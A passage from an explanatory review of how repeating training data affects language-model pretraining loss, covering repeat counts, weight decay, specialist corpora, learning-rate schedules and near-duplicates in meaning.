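Stronger weight decay is less promising when only a small pool of text is repeated, because most of the training text is fresh. By the fitted constants, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 would raise the loss of a 344M model trained on 6.9 billion fresh tokens by about 0.15 nats. In the runs of Chudnovsky and colleagues, repetition raised the loss of a model that size by only about 0.08 nats at the worst repeat count. Raising weight decay to 0.5 would add about 0.03 nats, so a moderate increase might be worth trying. This comparison applies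 constants from one set-up to another, so it is only a rough guide.

Changing the repeated text slightly on each pass has a similar trade-off. Chai and Xiong trained a 45M-parameter model and varied how they split words into tokens from one pass to the next. This raised the loss at four passes or fewer and lowered it at eight or more. From 4 to 16 passes, the loss rose by 0.054 bits per byte with this variation and by 0.218 without it.

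Another method replaces some of the input tokens with random ones while the model still has to predict the original text. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained a 336M-parameter model for about 22 passes on 7.4 million tokens of Korean or Japanese web text. Validation loss reached its minimum after about four passes and then climbed. Replacing 15% of the input tokens removed a little over a third of the climb but barely lowered the minimum, so a developer who could stop training at the minimum would gain little from the noise.

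### Why the penalty has no peak

The penalty only grows with model size when the whole corpus repeats, while a small repeated pool does the most harm at a middle size. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments hold different things fixed. In the small-pool experiments, more repeats mean a smaller pool, and the model can recover by training on fresh text after it memorizes the pool. Repeating the whole corpus more times doesn't shrink it, and there is no fresh text to help the model recover.

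Whole-corpus runs may also stop too early to show a second descent. In the 2022 small-pool experiment, the harmful band starts as low as 16 repeats only at about 5 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest model in the repeated runs behind the penalty law. If whole corpora behave similarly, those runs cover only the beginning of the rise. The team lists double descent among the things its law doesn't capture.

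Chai and Xiong went further, training large models for 32 passes over the same billion tokens and small ones for 64. Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in loss after 64 passes, but the 1B and 2B models were worse after 32 passes than after one. These results are consistent with a penalty that grows with model size, but they don't rule out a recovery at higher repeat counts or in much larger models.

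### What a repeated token is worth

The most recent estimate, from late September 2026, avoids fitting a formula to repeated runs. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, with 1 to 16 passes. For each repeated run, they found how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss, using measured results from single-pass runs. If that number is U_eq and the repeated run trained on D tokens in total, the average value of a repeated token is

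value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Suppose a model reads a billion tokens twice and performs as well as one that read 1.9 billion fresh tokens. The second reading was worth 0.9 billion fresh tokens, so each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

In the experiments, a token on the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. Further passes were worth less, especially in short training runs. Over eight passes, the average value was zero or below when the model trained on 5 tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 when it trained on 300. The average fell to one-half at roughly

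R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives about four or five passes for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten passes at 300. Model size made little difference beyond its effect on D/N. The value is an average over all the repeats, so the last pass is worth less than that average.

In runs that repeated all their data, loss was higher than with fresh text by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the quantity that Chai and Xiong also used for partly repeated corpora. Four passes at 20 tokens per parameter would raise the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte, which agrees with the 2023 finding. All of these models trained without weight decay, so the exact thresholds may differ in ordinary training.

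The timing of repeats can matter as much as their number. Chai and Xiong compared models that saw the same text the same number of times in different orders. Repeating each section of the corpus several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the order within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. This is a reason to spread copies across a training run, as the small-pool experiments did.

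### Specialist text inside a general corpus

Developers more often repeat a small specialist corpus without repeating the rest of the training data. This is close to the 2022 experimental design in which repetition did harm, except that developers want the model to learn the repeated material. They usually aim for a lower loss on new text of the same kind, and may accept some loss of performance elsewhere.

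Two 2026 studies reached different recommendations about how often to repeat such text.

| | *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | German, French, Swahili, mathematics, science, Wikipedia | Code, mathematics, Wikipedia, medicine |
| Unique specialist text | Fixed, for example at 50 million tokens | Grows with the training budget, at 2.5% to 10% of it |
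| Total training tokens | About 100 per parameter | The same ratio for every model, above 100 per parameter |
| Main measure | Loss on new specialist text | Loss on new specialist text, with a separate test on other text |
| Best repeat count | Up to 15–20 | About 3–6 |
| Effect of a larger model | Fewer repeats | Slightly more repeats |

The gap between 15–20 and 3–6 repeats may come from the size of the specialist corpus relative to the whole run. In the first study, 50 million German tokens made up 0.5% of a 10-billion-token run, so 20 repeats filled a tenth of it. In the second, the unique specialist text was at least 2.5% of the run, so six repeats filled at least 15%. In Chai and Xiong's fit for partly repeated corpora, harm rises faster than the repeated fraction, which is consistent with this explanation. But Li and colleagues found that the best number of repeats hardly changed as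 the specialist corpus grew from 2.5% to 10% of the run, so relative size can't be the whole explanation.

The conflict over model size is easier to resolve. Li and colleagues found that larger models did best with fewer repeats only when every model got the same amount of training data.

The German experiments fit this pattern. With 50 million unique tokens, the best share of German text was 9.5% for a 101M model and 1.9% for a 539M model. If those shares apply to full-length runs of 100 tokens per parameter, they amount to about 19 and 20 repeats. The best repeat count is lower for the larger model when the two are compared after the same number of tokens, at which point the larger model is much earlier in its run.

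Chai and Xiong found a similar contrast when repeating whole corpora. When every model had a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew with model size, at 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code it fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5.

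Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear model that learns separate facts, some common and some rare. Each training step reduces the error on facts the model hasn't fully learned, but it also fits noise in the examples. Training should stop when fitting noise adds more error than learning removes. A larger model can represent rarer facts, but with the same data it has few examples of them and soon starts fitting noise. If the data grow with the model, it has more examples of every fact and can usefully train for longer.

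They conclude that a repeat count that is safe for a small trial model is also safe for a larger one with the same number of tokens per parameter. This is useful to developers whose supply of specialist text grows with the model, but it doesn't apply to a fixed supply, which is the usual problem with a rare language or a private archive. The experiments also stopped at 7 repeats, and the small-pool runs suggest that a much higher count that is safe for a trial model may not be safe for the larger model.

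### Does the rest of the model suffer?

A lower loss on German or mathematics doesn't show that the model predicts other text equally well. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* optimizes only the loss on the scarce text, so its recommendation of 15–20 repeats applies only to how well the model predicts that text.

Li and colleagues separately tested how repeating mathematics documents affects performance on other text. They fixed the share of mathematics in the training data and used one, two or four copies of each document, with fewer unique documents as the number of copies rose, so the amount of web text stayed constant. Loss on scientific papers and news barely changed. This agrees with the 2022 experiment, in which a model with less than a billion parameters needed dozens of repeats before serious harm began, but Li and colleagues did not test more than four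 copies.

Repetition did raise loss on the repeated subject, but how much depended on the subject. Four copies of a mathematics document were nearly as useful as four different ones. With Wikipedia, two copies did little harm, but four gave a clearly higher loss than the same number of unique tokens.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of text tolerate repetition. Li and colleagues found that text with a low loss tolerated more repeats. Mathematics did best with 5 or 6, code with 4 or 5, and Wikipedia and medical text with 3 or 4. But Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm on more predictable text. They trained a separate 59M model on each of seven sources. After 16 passes, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen.

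Li and colleagues mixed each subject with fresh web text, whereas Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time, and this difference could matter. Li and colleagues also had only four subjects, too few to separate the effect of predictability from other differences between the subjects. For now, neither finding is a safe basis for choosing how many times to repeat a new kind of text.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how much repetition a model tolerates. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. Li and colleagues found that models tolerated fewer repeats when this reduction began earlier, and tolerated the most when the rate never fell. They suggest that small steps let a model fit the details of repeated documents more closely. A repeat count chosen under one schedule may therefore be too high under another.

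A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by accepting slightly worse text. In one experiment from the study of scarce corpora, researchers ranked web documents by quality and trained on repeated text from different parts of the ranking. Early in training, documents between the top 1% and the top 5% gave the best results. After about 5 billion tokens, a broader selection reaching down to the top 10% was better. By 30 billion tokens, its loss was 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1% alone, because the top 1% contained only 26 million tokens and had to be repeated so often.

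### When repeats beat fresh data

In all of these cases, repetition makes up for a shortage of text. Charton and Kempe reported in 2024 that it can help even when data is not scarce. In their experiments, repeating a small random subset of the training examples helped transformers learn arithmetic. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that repetition can improve generalization on some synthetic mathematical tasks.

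This seems to contradict the small-pool experiments, which also repeated a random subset. The difference may be that every arithmetic question of a given type follows the same rule, so a model that learns a few examples well may find the rule sooner. No rule fully predicts a web page, so a model that sees the same page enough times benefits from memorizing it instead. Repetition across training examples also helped small transformers at first on the artificial recall task described earlier, but too much of it caused overfitting.

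Ordinary text has not yet shown a similar benefit. Chai and Xiong trained 45M-parameter models on web text, code and books, with nine combinations of repeated fraction and repeat count, and ran each combination three times. On every source, fresh text gave a lower loss than every combination, and the gap grew with the repeat count.

The harm was modest, however, at about a quarter of what the whole-corpus formula would predict after allowing for the repeated fraction. Fresh text alongside the repeats seems to reduce the harm, which may also be why scarce German text could be repeated 15–20 times without much harm when it was mixed with English.

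### Duplicates in meaning

A corpus with no exact copies may still contain repetition, because different documents can say the same thing. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* tests whether a model treats such documents as duplicates. The researchers made altered versions of 1,000 educational web pages. Some versions had missing words, odd capitalization or random character changes, and others were machine translations into Chinese, French or German. The experiment did not include English paraphrases, though the theory would apply to them too.

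For each document, the team calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. They measured how closely the gradients of a page and its altered version pointed the same way, and compared this with pairs of unrelated English pages. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated pages. The gradients depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a page and its translation consistently had more similar gradients than unrelated pages did. Larger models also reached this point after fewer training steps.

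If this similarity means that the second document adds less, the same corpus is effectively smaller for a better model. The paper expresses this as

effective documents = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents the model sees, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the gradient that depends on meaning instead of wording. Suppose 10 million documents contain a million distinct meanings. The documents are then equivalent to about 5 million independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 1.7 million if ρ is 0.5. The formula assumes that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients, which is a strong simplification.

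Large corpora may also contain more near-duplicates in meaning than small samples suggest. The researchers used another model to represent about 190 million web pages as points in space, with similar pages close together. As they sampled more pages, the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour shrank at a predictable rate up to roughly 10 million pages, then much faster. In a corpus of machine-written text, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

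The paper has less evidence that these duplicates harm training. The team couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognize translations as duplicates, so they used exact copies instead, which they describe as a worst case. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small models did about as well with a limited pool as with an almost unlimited supply, but larger models did increasingly worse with the limited pool than with the larger supply.

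The training budget grew with the model while the pool stayed the same size, so the 344M model was trained on each document about ten times as often as the 34M model. Chai and Xiong's z would be roughly a hundred times higher for the larger model, which would predict a penalty that grows with model size from exact copies alone. This result therefore doesn't show that larger models are more sensitive to a given amount of repetition.

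Translations may also do less harm than exact copies because a model trained on an English page and its French translation can learn how the two languages correspond, even if it has already learned the facts on the page. Measuring the harm would require training a capable model on translated or reworded documents and comparing it with models trained on exact copies and on fresh text.
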